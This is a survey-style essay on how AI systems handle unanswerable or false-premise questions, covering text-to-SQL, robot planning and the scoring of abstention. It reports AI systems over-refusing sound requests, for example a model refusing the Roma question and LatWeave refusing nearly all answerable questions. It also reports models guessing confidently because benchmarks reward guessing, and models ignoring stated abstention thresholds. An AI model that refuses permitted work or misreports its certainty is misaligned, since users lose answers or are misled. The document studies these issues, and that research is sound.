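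One question asks how many serious allergies a patient has. The database lists the patient's allergies but not how severe they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the descriptions for the words "serious" and "severe", which treats any allergy described without those words as mild. GPT-5.4 noted that severity was missing but still counted all the allergies, which shows that detecting a flaw does not always lead to abstention. ChatGLM-5.1 explained that the database could not answer the question and wrote no query.

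People also fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid. If a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister", listeners who did not know about the sister accept that there is one. Linguists call this *accommodation*, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it works when the new information is uncontroversial. It is usually harmless in conversation because the speaker knows whether the sister exists. But a doctor who asks a system about serious allergies may have a different definition in mind from the one the model uses, and will see only a number unless the system also displays the query or an explanation.

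Stronger prompts changed the kinds of mistakes models made. Between the plain prompt and the assertion, the share of failures involving assumption injection fell from 81.0% to 31.1%, while the share involving misuse of the available evidence rose from 1.5% to 58.1%. Such misuse includes treating a few sample rows as the whole database or denying that a listed column exists.

Claude Opus 5.5 made a mistake of this kind on a sound question, "When did Roma host the Olympic Games?" It refused because Roma was not among the rows in its prompt. The question presupposes that Roma hosted the Games, so the model was right to look for evidence, but the prompt contained only a sample of the database, and one query to the full database would have shown whether Roma was a host.

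The benchmark does not follow either philosopher consistently. When asked for the episode that both won and lost an award, GPT-6.1-Sol wrote a query for episodes with both results. The benchmark counts this as a failure, though on Russell's view an empty result would be a correct answer. But for Roma, the benchmark requires a query even if the result might be empty. *PRACTIQ*, the dataset of conversations about databases, would class a question about a missing value as unanswerable. The over-refusal rate a test reports therefore depends partly on which convention its designers chose.

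### Instructions about objects that are not there

Robots can receive instructions with false premises too. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, gave 12 language models household tasks together with a list of the objects in a simulated scene. The models had to turn each task into formal goals, such as "the book is on the shelf". The researchers created mismatches in four ways:

- They mentioned an irrelevant object that was not there, such as a printer the robot should avoid bumping into.
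- They removed an object that the task needed.
- They renamed objects in the scene, for example from "bucket" to "pail".
- They replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one.

Adding a distractor or renaming objects leaves the task possible, so the model should still produce goals, but it should produce none when removing a necessary object or replacing the scene makes the task impossible.

Replacing the scene raised hallucination rates the most. In VirtualHome, the harder of the two simulated environments, 1.0% of the objects that GPT-4o mentioned did not exist when it had the normal prompts, compared with 36.8% when the scene was replaced. Across all the tests, hallucination rates rose to as much as 40 times their normal level. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, at 6.0% with replaced scenes. These models are now old, but some of their mistakes show a limit of certain checks that applies whichever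 model writes the plan.

A model told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none turned on the shower. Another model, told to pick up a cat, responded that there was no cat and chose a pair of trousers instead. A program that checked whether the objects in these plans were present would have accepted both plans, because the shower and the trousers were in the scene. PRECISE instead checks the input, requiring every word of a question to match something. A similar rule would have rejected both instructions because "washing machine" and "cat" matched nothing in the scene.

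Cases like these were common. Chakraborty and colleagues looked at the responses from five of the larger models that mentioned no nonexistent object, and counted how often the model had refused or left the plan empty, which was correct in every case. The rates ranged from 17.3% to 73.7% with replaced scenes in VirtualHome, and from 2.7% to 20.0% when the scene lacked only a necessary object.

Specific error messages helped. When the scene was replaced, Llama-3-8B's goals included 66% of the missing objects the researchers checked for. A general message that the response was inconsistent with the scene reduced this to 59%, and a message naming the absent objects reduced it to 25%. A program can produce the more specific message by comparing two lists, but the model still included absent objects fairly often after receiving it. A program that blocks the plan works even when the model doesn't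 correct its goals.

Input checks also have weaknesses. A robot whose word list did not connect "bucket" with "pail" would refuse a task it could do. "Write an email" requires a computer but doesn't mention one, so every word could match the scene even if there were no computer. The robot would need a separate list of what each task requires to catch this.

### False premises and lack of knowledge

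A model may not know when a little-known town councillor was born. The question is sound, but the model should abstain because its answer would probably be wrong. "Who is the governor of the state of Chicago?" has no right answer because Chicago is not a state, so knowing more about governors would not help. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, argues that a system needs separate signals for these two problems.

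Wagner gave five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and divided the answerable ones by whether the model got them right. Small classifiers then tried to predict correctness and answerability, using either the model's confidence in its answer or its internal state before answering. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models (0.5 is chance):

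| Source of the signal | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Confidence somewhat predicted whether an answer was right but hardly predicted whether the question had an answer. A single confidence threshold therefore cannot catch both wrong answers and unanswerable questions well.

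The near-perfect scores based on the models' internal state overstate what the models can detect. The unanswerable questions came from different sources than the answerable ones and used different vocabulary, so a classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.87. Many of the unanswerable questions were philosophical questions with no settled answer, not questions with false premises.

For a fairer test, Wagner used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rested on a false presupposition. Confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58 at separating the two halves, so the models answered the flawed questions about as confidently as the sound ones. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound scored 0.43 to 0.67. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states scored 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the words alone. This test gives better evidence that confidence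 doesn't reveal false premises, but it doesn't compare false premises with gaps in knowledge, because the long answers couldn't be marked right or wrong with a simple answer key.

A model's confidence can sometimes reveal a false premise. When Wagner invented country names and asked one of the models about them, its confidence separated these questions from ones about real countries with a score of 0.90. The model was evidently less confident about unfamiliar names. False premises made of familiar words are harder to detect this way.

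A warning about false premises had much the same effect as in *PremiseSQL*. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false premises. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them but also 57% of sound questions, in one case denying that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions.

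Wagner then used the internal-state classifier to choose which questions received the warning. Llama challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions. With equal numbers of false-premise and sound questions, the share of challenges that targeted a false premise rose from 56% to 75%, but the model left more false premises unchallenged. A model can also challenge a premise without correcting it. When Llama received the warning on every question, an automatic check confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of the false premises.

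All five models are small, and Wagner does not claim that the pattern holds for the largest ones. Small models still matter because they run on phones and other devices. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model already deployed on users' devices. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises but refused 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. *PremiseSQL* shows that newer and stronger models also accept many flawed questions.

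### What a rule-based check would catch

Russell's analysis of "the" suggests a check that needs no estimate of confidence. Before answering a question about "the so-and-so", a program can count the entries that fit the description:

| Entries that fit | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | The state of Chicago | Refuse and name the failed premise |
| One | The state of Ohio | Answer |
| Several | The city of Springfield, with two in the table | Refuse or ask which one |

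The check works for any description the system can turn into a query. It catches some missing conditions as well as false premises. For example, if a table holds Ohio's population for several years and the question doesn't include a year, several rows will match.

PRECISE's rules would probably catch many of the other flaws in *PremiseSQL*. Email addresses, Oscar nominations and "serious" would match nothing in the database, provided nobody had added them to the word list. PRECISE would also refuse the question about the episode that won and lost, because both words are values of the same column and it can use each column only once. The same rule would make it refuse a sensible question about episodes that either won or lost, so the refusal does not depend on detecting a contradiction.

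Rules have the clearest advantage over the models tested when a question is ambiguous. PRECISE searches for every reading it can express, so it would find both population and area for "the size of Ohio". It could still miss that "sales" is ambiguous if the database had a column for units sold but revenue required multiplying units by price.

A count of zero also does not prove that a question's premise is false. The toy database lists three states, so "the state of Texas" fails the check just as "the state of Chicago" does, and a program that replied "Texas is not a state" would be wrong. Unless its designers know that the list is complete, the program can safely say only that the database has no state called Texas.

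Many presuppositions concern things that no table records. "When did Cleveland stop being the largest city in Ohio?" presupposes that Cleveland was once the largest. The toy database holds only current populations, so a system can use it to confirm that Columbus is larger today but not to test the claim about the past. A strict system would refuse the question because it has no historical data, and would give the same refusal if Cleveland had never been the largest city.

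## What refusing costs, and the alternatives to it

A system that refuses to say when Cleveland stopped being Ohio's largest city avoids a false answer, but the user still has no date. The argument for refusing anyway assumes that users cannot check the answer, that a wrong answer is worse for them than no answer, and that they can see a refusal but not an error.

### Whether users can check the answer

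Wu designed for people like a regional sales manager who cannot read SQL and sees only a sentence with a number in it. A software agent that reads a figure and acts on it is in the same position. But Wu says a system that generates queries freely is better for an analyst who reads each query before trusting it.

However, people who can read a query may still miss its errors. Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, asked 20 students proficient in SQL to judge whether queries written by a language model answered the intended questions. Each student judged one whole query and one that a program had split into blocks, each with its own sub-question. The students caught 36% of the errors in whole queries and 91% in divided ones, and they never rejected a correct query that had been divided. The difference is large, but the counts are small (91%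 appears to be 10 of 11).

One of the paper's examples is a question about items ordered in quantities below 20% of the average for the same part. A faulty SQL query might use the average for all parts and still look plausible as a whole. When the query is divided into blocks, one block should return the threshold for a given part, and a reader can see that its SQL does not take a part as input. So whether users can check an answer depends on both their skills and how the interface presents the query.

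### When a delay costs more than an error

Wu argues that people can base decisions on a wrong figure, while a refusal only causes a delay. But in Wu's own example, the sales manager turns to an analyst and waits two days, by which time the answer may no longer matter.

The threshold rule for answering applies when a refusal scores zero. If a refusal instead loses d points, a system should answer when its probability of being right is above (L − d)/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for an error. With an error penalty of 3, a refusal penalty of 1 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. If the two penalties are equal, the system should always guess.

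Refusing also loses right answers when confidence scores don't perfectly separate them from wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of questions wrong and ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. If the 5% is a share of all questions, as the paper's figures suggest, the model would go from 75 right and 25 wrong answers per 100 questions to 36 right and 5 wrong. Losing 39 right answers to avoid 20 errors is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about twice the reward for a right answer. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature, the model still lost about 28% of its right answers.

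### What users do after a refusal

Users who see a refusal know that they still need an answer, and what they do next can undo the benefit of refusing. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, studied an assistant that answers from more than 4,000 World Bank reports and says "I don't know", with a reason, when the reports do not support an answer. Over 2,200 people in 116 countries used it during a five-month trial, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them.

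Most interviewees valued the refusals, and several took them as signs of gaps in the research. But one described systematically rephrasing questions until they got an answer. Another said they would turn to Google after repeated refusals, and a third found "I don't know" rude and would have preferred "do you mean?" Many participants already trusted World Bank reports, so other users might be less patient.

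Rephrasing helps with an unknown word such as "denizens", but it is riskier when the database lacks the fact. Suppose a user asks for the population of greater Cleveland and the toy system refuses because "greater" matches nothing. If the user deletes that word, the system returns 0.37 million, the population of the city alone. The answer passes every check, and the user may not realise that the question has changed.

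With statistical abstention, each new attempt also gives a false answer another chance to get past the threshold. If each rewording of an unanswerable question had an independent 10% chance of producing a false answer that got past it, five attempts would produce at least one false answer 41% of the time.

People also change tools. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) studied people using web search and a chatbot. Participants often changed their approach when a search was not helping, and one returned to the chatbot because reading everything seemed too much. If a refusal leads a user to switch to a system that always answers, the user may still get a wrong answer, only later.

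### How people rate systems that refuse

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with an AI system's responses. One group saw nine true and nine false answers. For the other groups, refusals replaced two or four of the answers. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones.

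A bare refusal scored about 1.2 for satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. When only two of the 18 responses were refusals, adding a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the score to 1.91. With four refusals, adding a reason raised it only to 1.41, which was not a statistically significant increase. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such ratings could teach it to guess.

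The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the system as a whole. But participants with a strong need for definite answers rated refusing systems lower and were worse at telling true answers from false ones.

Participants did not consider the answers from refusing systems more accurate, and in this experiment they were right. The researchers rotated the refusals across questions, so half the remaining answers were false in every group. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would respond if refusals removed mostly errors. Participants also did not have to act on any of the answers.

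Abstention can make some people more willing to accept advice. In Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser withheld advice on two of the decisions. Both groups then received advice on the last two, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to the recommended option:

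| Participants | Adviser always advised | Adviser sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% or so most confident in their financial skills | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop for everyone else was small enough to be due to chance. The rise among self-rated experts may partly reflect the advice given to the comparison group. In cases where the system abstained for the other group, participants in the comparison group were advised to switch to another good option, even if they had already chosen well. This might have made the experts among them less receptive later on.

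### Three conditions for refusing

Wu proposes that a design like the template system pays when three conditions hold: users take the output as fact, their questions repeat a few forms with different values, and errors cost more than refusals. Three cases give different results:

| Condition | Ward bed count | Brainstorming session | Legal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output taken as fact | Yes, the clinician sees only a number | No, people judge the ideas themselves | Depends on whether the user reads the cited cases |
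| Repetitive questions | Yes, mostly wards, measures and times | No | Some, such as filing deadlines |
| Errors costlier than refusals | Usually | No | Usually |

Wu has sketched the ward system but not built it. A question about free beds "overnight" depends on when the shift starts and ends, so the confirmation has to include those times. Refusing a request in the middle of the night does little harm only if somebody else can supply the number, so Wu suggests passing refused requests to an analyst on call.

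Brainstorming meets none of the three conditions. A person can discard a bad idea in seconds, and a system that offered only approved ideas couldn't supply the new ones that brainstorming is meant to produce.

Refusal suits only part of legal search, which Wu does not discuss. A program can check whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation appears in it, and refuse if either check fails. But it cannot use a fixed set of templates to decide whether the case supports a new argument. When questions are too varied for templates but the other two conditions hold, Wu recommends a hybrid that uses a template when one matches and otherwise passes the question to a language model, without relying on a confidence score. For a lawyer who reads every cited case, the first condition fails as well, and an ordinary generative tool may be more useful.

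### Asking a clarifying question

A system that cannot settle on a reading can ask the user for the missing detail. This works for "What is the size of Ohio?" but not for a question about the mayor of Cleveland, because no reply from the user can supply the missing data.

Asking for clarification too often is a form of over-refusal. *SANE* (Gattung, Krüger and Reischl, 2026) tested an interface to a database of drug experiments. A compressed version of the language model Llama 3.1 first decided whether a question contained enough context, then either wrote SQL or asked for clarification. It handled 556 of 572 questions correctly. Ten of the 16 failures involved a wrong judgement about missing context. The researchers name overly cautious requests for clarification as a common kind of failure, though these affected fewer than 2% of all questions.

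The system did worse on the 22 questions that left out needed context, mishandling four of them. Its overall accuracy may also be hard to match with real users, because the researchers generated the questions from the database and gave the model worked examples from the same field. Without the examples, accuracy fell to 29.9%.

Answering a clarifying question can also require knowledge that users lack. *Query Carefully* (2025) points out that in conversational text-to-SQL systems, users must identify the relevant columns themselves or receive descriptions of them. A biologist can probably say which of two drug measurements they want, but a visitor to the laboratory may not know the difference.

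### Confirming the reading

A system can restate its reading and let the user accept or reject it, instead of asking an open question. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023), in *Did You Mean...?*, compared this with refusing when confidence is low. A semantic parser translated requests to a digital assistant into small programs. The confidence in a program was the probability of its least certain token. A second model turned the program back into English, and people judged whether this paraphrase matched the original request.

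The researchers chose 100 programs with confidence below 0.6, ten from each of ten equal bands. Three people judged each paraphrase and accepted or rejected it by majority vote. The researchers also reran the parser on the accepted paraphrases, which removed typing errors and odd wording from the input.

| Method | Programs run | Right | Wrong | Score if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 33 | 67 | −34 |
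| Refuse if confidence is below 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Run if the user accepts the paraphrase | 68 | 31 | 37 | −6 |
| Parse the accepted paraphrase again | 68 | 40 | 28 | 12 |

The threshold blocked 51 of the 67 wrong programs but also 17 of the 33 right ones. People accepted 31 of the 33 right programs but blocked only 30 of the 67 wrong ones, so confirmation alone mainly recovered coverage. Reparsing the paraphrase gave the best balance when the penalty L was low, but if L is above about 1.4, running none of these 100 programs scores higher than any method in the table.

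Some mistakes came from the paraphrases. The model that wrote them could misdescribe a program, and two programs that did different things could get paraphrases with the same meaning. The judges were also checking other people's requests, so they had to infer what the user had meant.

Later designs address the first problem by tying the text more closely to the query. Wu's system generates the confirmation and the query from the same template, so a language model cannot misdescribe the query. Zhang and colleagues split the query into blocks, but they keep the original and ensure that the blocks recombine into a query with exactly the same meaning. In a test on 305 questions with three language models as checkers, splitting the queries raised the share of errors they caught by 7 to 17 percentage points, and more than 90% of their rejections were still correct.

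Users who find an error still have to fix it. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) cites an earlier finding that interactive tools for repairing queries were not significantly faster or more accurate than editing the SQL by hand.

### Returning every reading

A system can also show all the readings it considers possible. If a user asks for the size of Ohio, it could give both the population and the area, and the user could ignore the one they did not want. Choosing between readings is harder when the list is long or the readings sound alike.

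Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme tested such lists on another 100 requests, this time from the full range of confidence. People saw up to ten paraphrases and could pick one or rewrite the request. They rewrote seven requests and picked a paraphrase for the other 93. The parser's first choice had been right for 54 of these. People's choices corrected five wrong programs and replaced four right ones with wrong ones, so the number of right programs rose only to 55.

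Most of the harm occurred at medium confidence, where people often had to choose between paraphrases that seemed equivalent but stood for slightly different programs. A menu that offers "population" and "area" avoids this because it shows only what differs between the readings.

### Returning only the parts that are certain

A system may have high confidence in its parse of most of a sentence but low confidence in one phrase. In *Precision-biased Parsing and High-Quality Parse Selection*, Goldberg and Elhadad (2012) let a parser abstain on individual words. They used parsers that link each word to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun. They ran three parsers on the same text and kept a link only if all three agreed.

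The combined system linked 84.2% of the words, with 96% precision. Each parser alone linked every word, and 87% to 89% of its links were correct. Per 100 words, the combined system made about 81 correct links and 3 incorrect ones, compared with 89 and 11 for the best single parser, so the combined system lost about one correct link for each error it avoided.

Abstaining on whole sentences reduces coverage far more. The three parsers agreed on every word in only 24.6% of sentences, and precision on those sentences was 97.8%. Goldberg and Elhadad argue that partial parses are useful for tasks such as extracting facts from large collections of text, where a program can skip a doubtful link and find the same information elsewhere.

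Ignoring part of a database question can make the answer wrong. If a system understands "What is the largest city" but cannot link "in Ohio" to the rest, answering only the part it understands gives Chicago. Microsoft's English Query made errors of this kind. A partial answer is safer if the interface shows what the system left out, for example by stating that Chicago is the largest city in the whole table and that the system ignored "in Ohio".

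### Answering with stated doubt

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should answer and state honestly how sure it is. They define hallucination as a *confident* error, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning does not count as one. In their proposal, "I am uncertain" should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. The model's wording must therefore match its internal state, which they consider more feasible than teaching it to recognise all its errors. Users would still get the correct answers that a strict confidence threshold would withhold.

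The proposal does not cover errors that the model would repeat every time. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and think only better knowledge will fix them. Changing the definition also leaves the number of wrong answers unchanged, so the benefit depends on what people do with the warnings.

The evidence on that point is mixed. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved trust, satisfaction and accuracy. But *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants in which stated confidence made overconfidence worse. People answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer, with or without its confidence:

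| What people saw | Accuracy before and after | Own confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63% → 69% | 67% → 78% |
| Answer and stated confidence | 62% → 70% | 69% → 85% |

The gap between people's confidence and their accuracy grew from about 4 percentage points to 9 when they saw only the answer, and from about 6 to 15 when they also saw the model's confidence. A model with better-calibrated confidence might have had a different effect.

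A warning also has to reach whoever acts on the answer. The sales manager may copy an uncertain figure into a presentation without the warning, and a program that reads only the number will never receive it.

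## How systems that can abstain are scored

A test of systems that can abstain has to assign a value to a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Changing those values can change which system ranks first, even if every response stays the same.

### Two models and three penalties

OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
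|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Under the earlier scoring rule, in which each wrong answer loses L points, the totals per 100 questions are:

| System | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| A system that never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini gave two more right answers per 100 questions than the other system, but 49 more wrong ones. It scores two points higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, and falls behind once the penalty for each wrong answer exceeds 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04.

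A system that never answers beats both models at penalties of 1 and 3. It provides no information, but its score of zero is a useful baseline. A model scores below zero when it loses more points through wrong answers than it gains through right ones, which happens whenever its precision is below L/(1 + L). This is also the threshold for giving a single answer. The precision of gpt-5-thinking-mini was 22/48, or 46%, slightly less than the 50% it needed at a penalty of 1. The precision of o4-mini was 24%.

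A model with a negative score may still answer many questions correctly. At a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored 1 instead of −4 if it had withheld five more of its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

Accuracy also depends on how willing a model is to guess. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues reran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA. With the plain questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When told to make a best guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, while o4-mini got 20.2%. The original lead of o4-mini therefore came from guessing more, not from knowing more. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per 100 with the added instruction, but got only about 6 of them right.

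### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which put the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in the question itself. A question might end with a note that abstaining earns 75% credit. Without such rules, a model has no basis for setting how cautious to be, because the harm an error does depends on the use. An invented acronym, for example, does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator.

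Most tests reward guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it may still score "I don't know" lower than an answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose among models and methods, so a method that prevents errors by abstaining can make a model look worse.

To test whether open rubrics would change this, the researchers gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four leading models, with and without the consistency check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. These are the average scores per question, before and after adding the check:

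| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

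The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores. When the rule was stated, every model scored higher with the check, both at these penalties and at penalties of 3 and 9. The negative scores mentioned earlier were the ones without the check at those two higher penalties.

The gains at L = 0 come from a different procedure. Abstaining cannot help when errors carry no penalty, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers. The results show that a second attempt is useful, but not that a method that abstains can outperform others on accuracy.

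How much the check helps also depends more on the penalty than on the wording. At L = 1, it helped even when the rule was not stated in the question. Stating the rule mainly let the models adjust without the check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 at L = 1, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 46% right instead of 37% when the instructions told it to guess.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a threshold. A model could do well with open rubrics and still misjudge how cautious to be when the user gives no threshold. Their scoring also has no category for an answer such as "I would guess 1998", which is neither a plain answer nor an abstention.

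### Whether models apply the stated rule

A model may abstain more under an open rubric because the prompt mentions abstaining, regardless of the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two effects in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase in threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds.

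Moon also checked whether decisions on individual questions were consistent across thresholds. A model whose confidence in an answer stays fixed should never withhold that answer at one threshold and give it at a higher one. One of the 12 versions was inconsistent in this way on as many as 40% of the questions.

The models might have failed because they could not estimate their own chances of being right. To test this, Moon supplied the probability as well as the threshold, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average score was 0.037. A model that responded gradually to the numbers would also score well below 1, but not this low.

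The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the confidence threshold for answering rose, in all cases but one. Other studies found a weak response. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a varied set of models still answered almost every question when the penalties for wrong answers were high enough that they should have abstained often. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes prompts for 11 frontier models, including one with a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, under which a model should answer only if it is 99% sure. Even the prompt without a penalty allowed "I don't know" as a reply, so merely mentioning abstention could not explain a difference between the versions. According to Moon, stated penalties only partly changed the models' decisions.

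Moon concludes that tests with open rubrics should report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. A developer can also have a program compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Coverage then cannot rise when the threshold rises, but the results still depend on the confidence scores. When Moon calibrated such a program on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse at a threshold of 75% than adding the "I abstain" line.

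### Credit for refusing unanswerable questions

The scores so far give abstention the same value on every question. On a question with no answer, however, refusing is the right response, and a test can reward it like a right answer. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, do this for text-to-SQL with a *reliability score*. Each question earns:

| Question | Right query | Wrong query | Abstention |
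|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | −L | 0 |
| Unanswerable | not possible | −L | 1 |

The reliability score is the average score per question, as a percentage. Lee and colleagues use penalties of 0, 10 and N, where N is the number of questions in the test. At a penalty of N, one error makes the reliability score negative even if every other response is right.

Suppose a test of the toy database has ten answerable questions and ten unanswerable ones, such as the question about Cleveland's mayor:

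| System | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 10 refused | 10 refused | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cautious | 3 right, 7 refused | 10 refused | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Bold | 7 right, 1 wrong, 2 refused | 9 refused, 1 answered | 80% | 70% | −20% |
| Answers everything | 8 right, 2 wrong | 10 answered | 40% | −20% | −560% |

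The bold system earns 7 + 9 = 16 points and makes two errors, so its score is (16 − 2L)/20. The cautious system earns 13 points and makes no errors, so its score is 13/20. The bold system scores higher if L is below 1.5, and the cautious system scores higher if L is above 1.5.

The extra credit also changes when a system should answer. Let p be the probability that its query is right, and u the probability that the question is unanswerable. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average and refusing earns u, so the system should answer if

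p > (L + u)/(1 + L).

With a wrong-answer penalty of L = 1 and a probability of u = 0.3 that the question is unanswerable, the system should answer only if its query is at least 65% likely to be right, instead of 50%. Even with no penalty for wrong answers, it should refuse if the question is more likely to be unanswerable than the query is to be right, whereas plain accuracy never gives a reason to refuse.

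Lee and colleagues tested systems based on models that are now old, such as T5 and GPT-3.5, but the results show how the score behaves. One of their four datasets has 527 answerable and 527 unanswerable questions. The best system on this dataset at L = 0 scored 75.0%, but the same system scored −39.8% at L = 10. The best system at L = 10 scored 50.1%. It wrote a query for only one question and got it right, so it scored 0.1 points more than a system that refused every question.

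The scores on the flight dataset are also easy to misread. One system scored 54.5% at L = 0 and 51.4% at L = 10, the best result at that penalty. The published figures imply that it refused all 476 unanswerable questions but answered only 46 of the 476 answerable ones, 43 of them correctly. Its three errors lowered its score to −245.5% at the strictest penalty.

Lee and colleagues call a system deployable if it scores above zero, and they acknowledge that a system that refuses every question qualifies. A fairer baseline is the score from refusing everything, which equals the share of unanswerable questions in the test. That share is 50% in TrustSQL. If one in ten of a company's real questions had no answer, refusing everything would score 10%.

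### Good at refusing and little else

LatWeave, the system described in *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), refuses unanswerable questions very reliably, but in one test it also refused nearly everything else. A language model first extracts facts from documents into a structured store. When a user asks a question, a language model translates it into a set of conditions, and an ordinary program looks for entries that meet them all. If there are none, the system refuses, without using a confidence score. For example, it can return a whale when asked for aquatic mammals, but it refuses when asked for terrestrial whales because no entry fits.

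The researchers tested its refusals on IIRC, a collection of questions about passages that often omit the answer. These are the results for the 130 questions they had set aside for the final test:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 answerable | 1 | 1 | 93 |
| 35 unanswerable | – | 1 | 34 |

LatWeave correctly refused 34 of 35 unanswerable questions (97.1%), but it answered only 1 of 95 answerable questions correctly. A program that refused every question would have refused all 35 unanswerable ones and lost only that one correct answer. On the TrustSQL score, LatWeave gets 35 points out of 130 when the penalty L is 0, the same as refusing everything, and less at any higher penalty.

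The paper reports a "precision measure" of 94.4% for LatWeave, which is the rate of correct abstention multiplied by 1 minus the rate at which the system answered unanswerable questions. Both factors are 34/35, so the measure is just the rate of correct abstention squared, and it ignores answerable questions. Precision in the usual sense is 33%, because one of the system's three answers was right. The paper also says LatWeave "resolved" 24 of the answerable questions, but LatWeave then refused to answer 22 of them.

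Ren, Fan and colleagues report the low rate of right answers, and argue that refusing was correct where the store lacked the needed facts. LatWeave refused 93 answerable questions; the store lacked the answers to 43 of them and held the other 50, which the system did not reach. Some questions required calculation, which LatWeave does not attempt. Excluding the 23 questions whose answers are calculated values still leaves one right answer out of 72.

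LatWeave did far better where its store was more complete. It correctly answered 86.5% of a set of 1,258 questions built from templates. On 39,093 questions about films, its list of answers included at least one right entry for 99.75% of the questions, but the whole list was exactly right for only 67.1%. The other lists usually contained one or two wrong or extra entries, which a user could not easily spot.

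### Paired tasks

Reporting results on answerable questions as well would expose a system that refuses everything. But if the answerable and unanswerable questions differ in topic or vocabulary, a system can still do well by recognising which set a question comes from, as Wagner's word-based classifier did. A stricter test pairs each answerable question with a nearly identical unanswerable one, as *PremiseSQL* does. With the toy database, "What is the population of the state of Ohio?" could be paired with the same question about "the state of Chicago".

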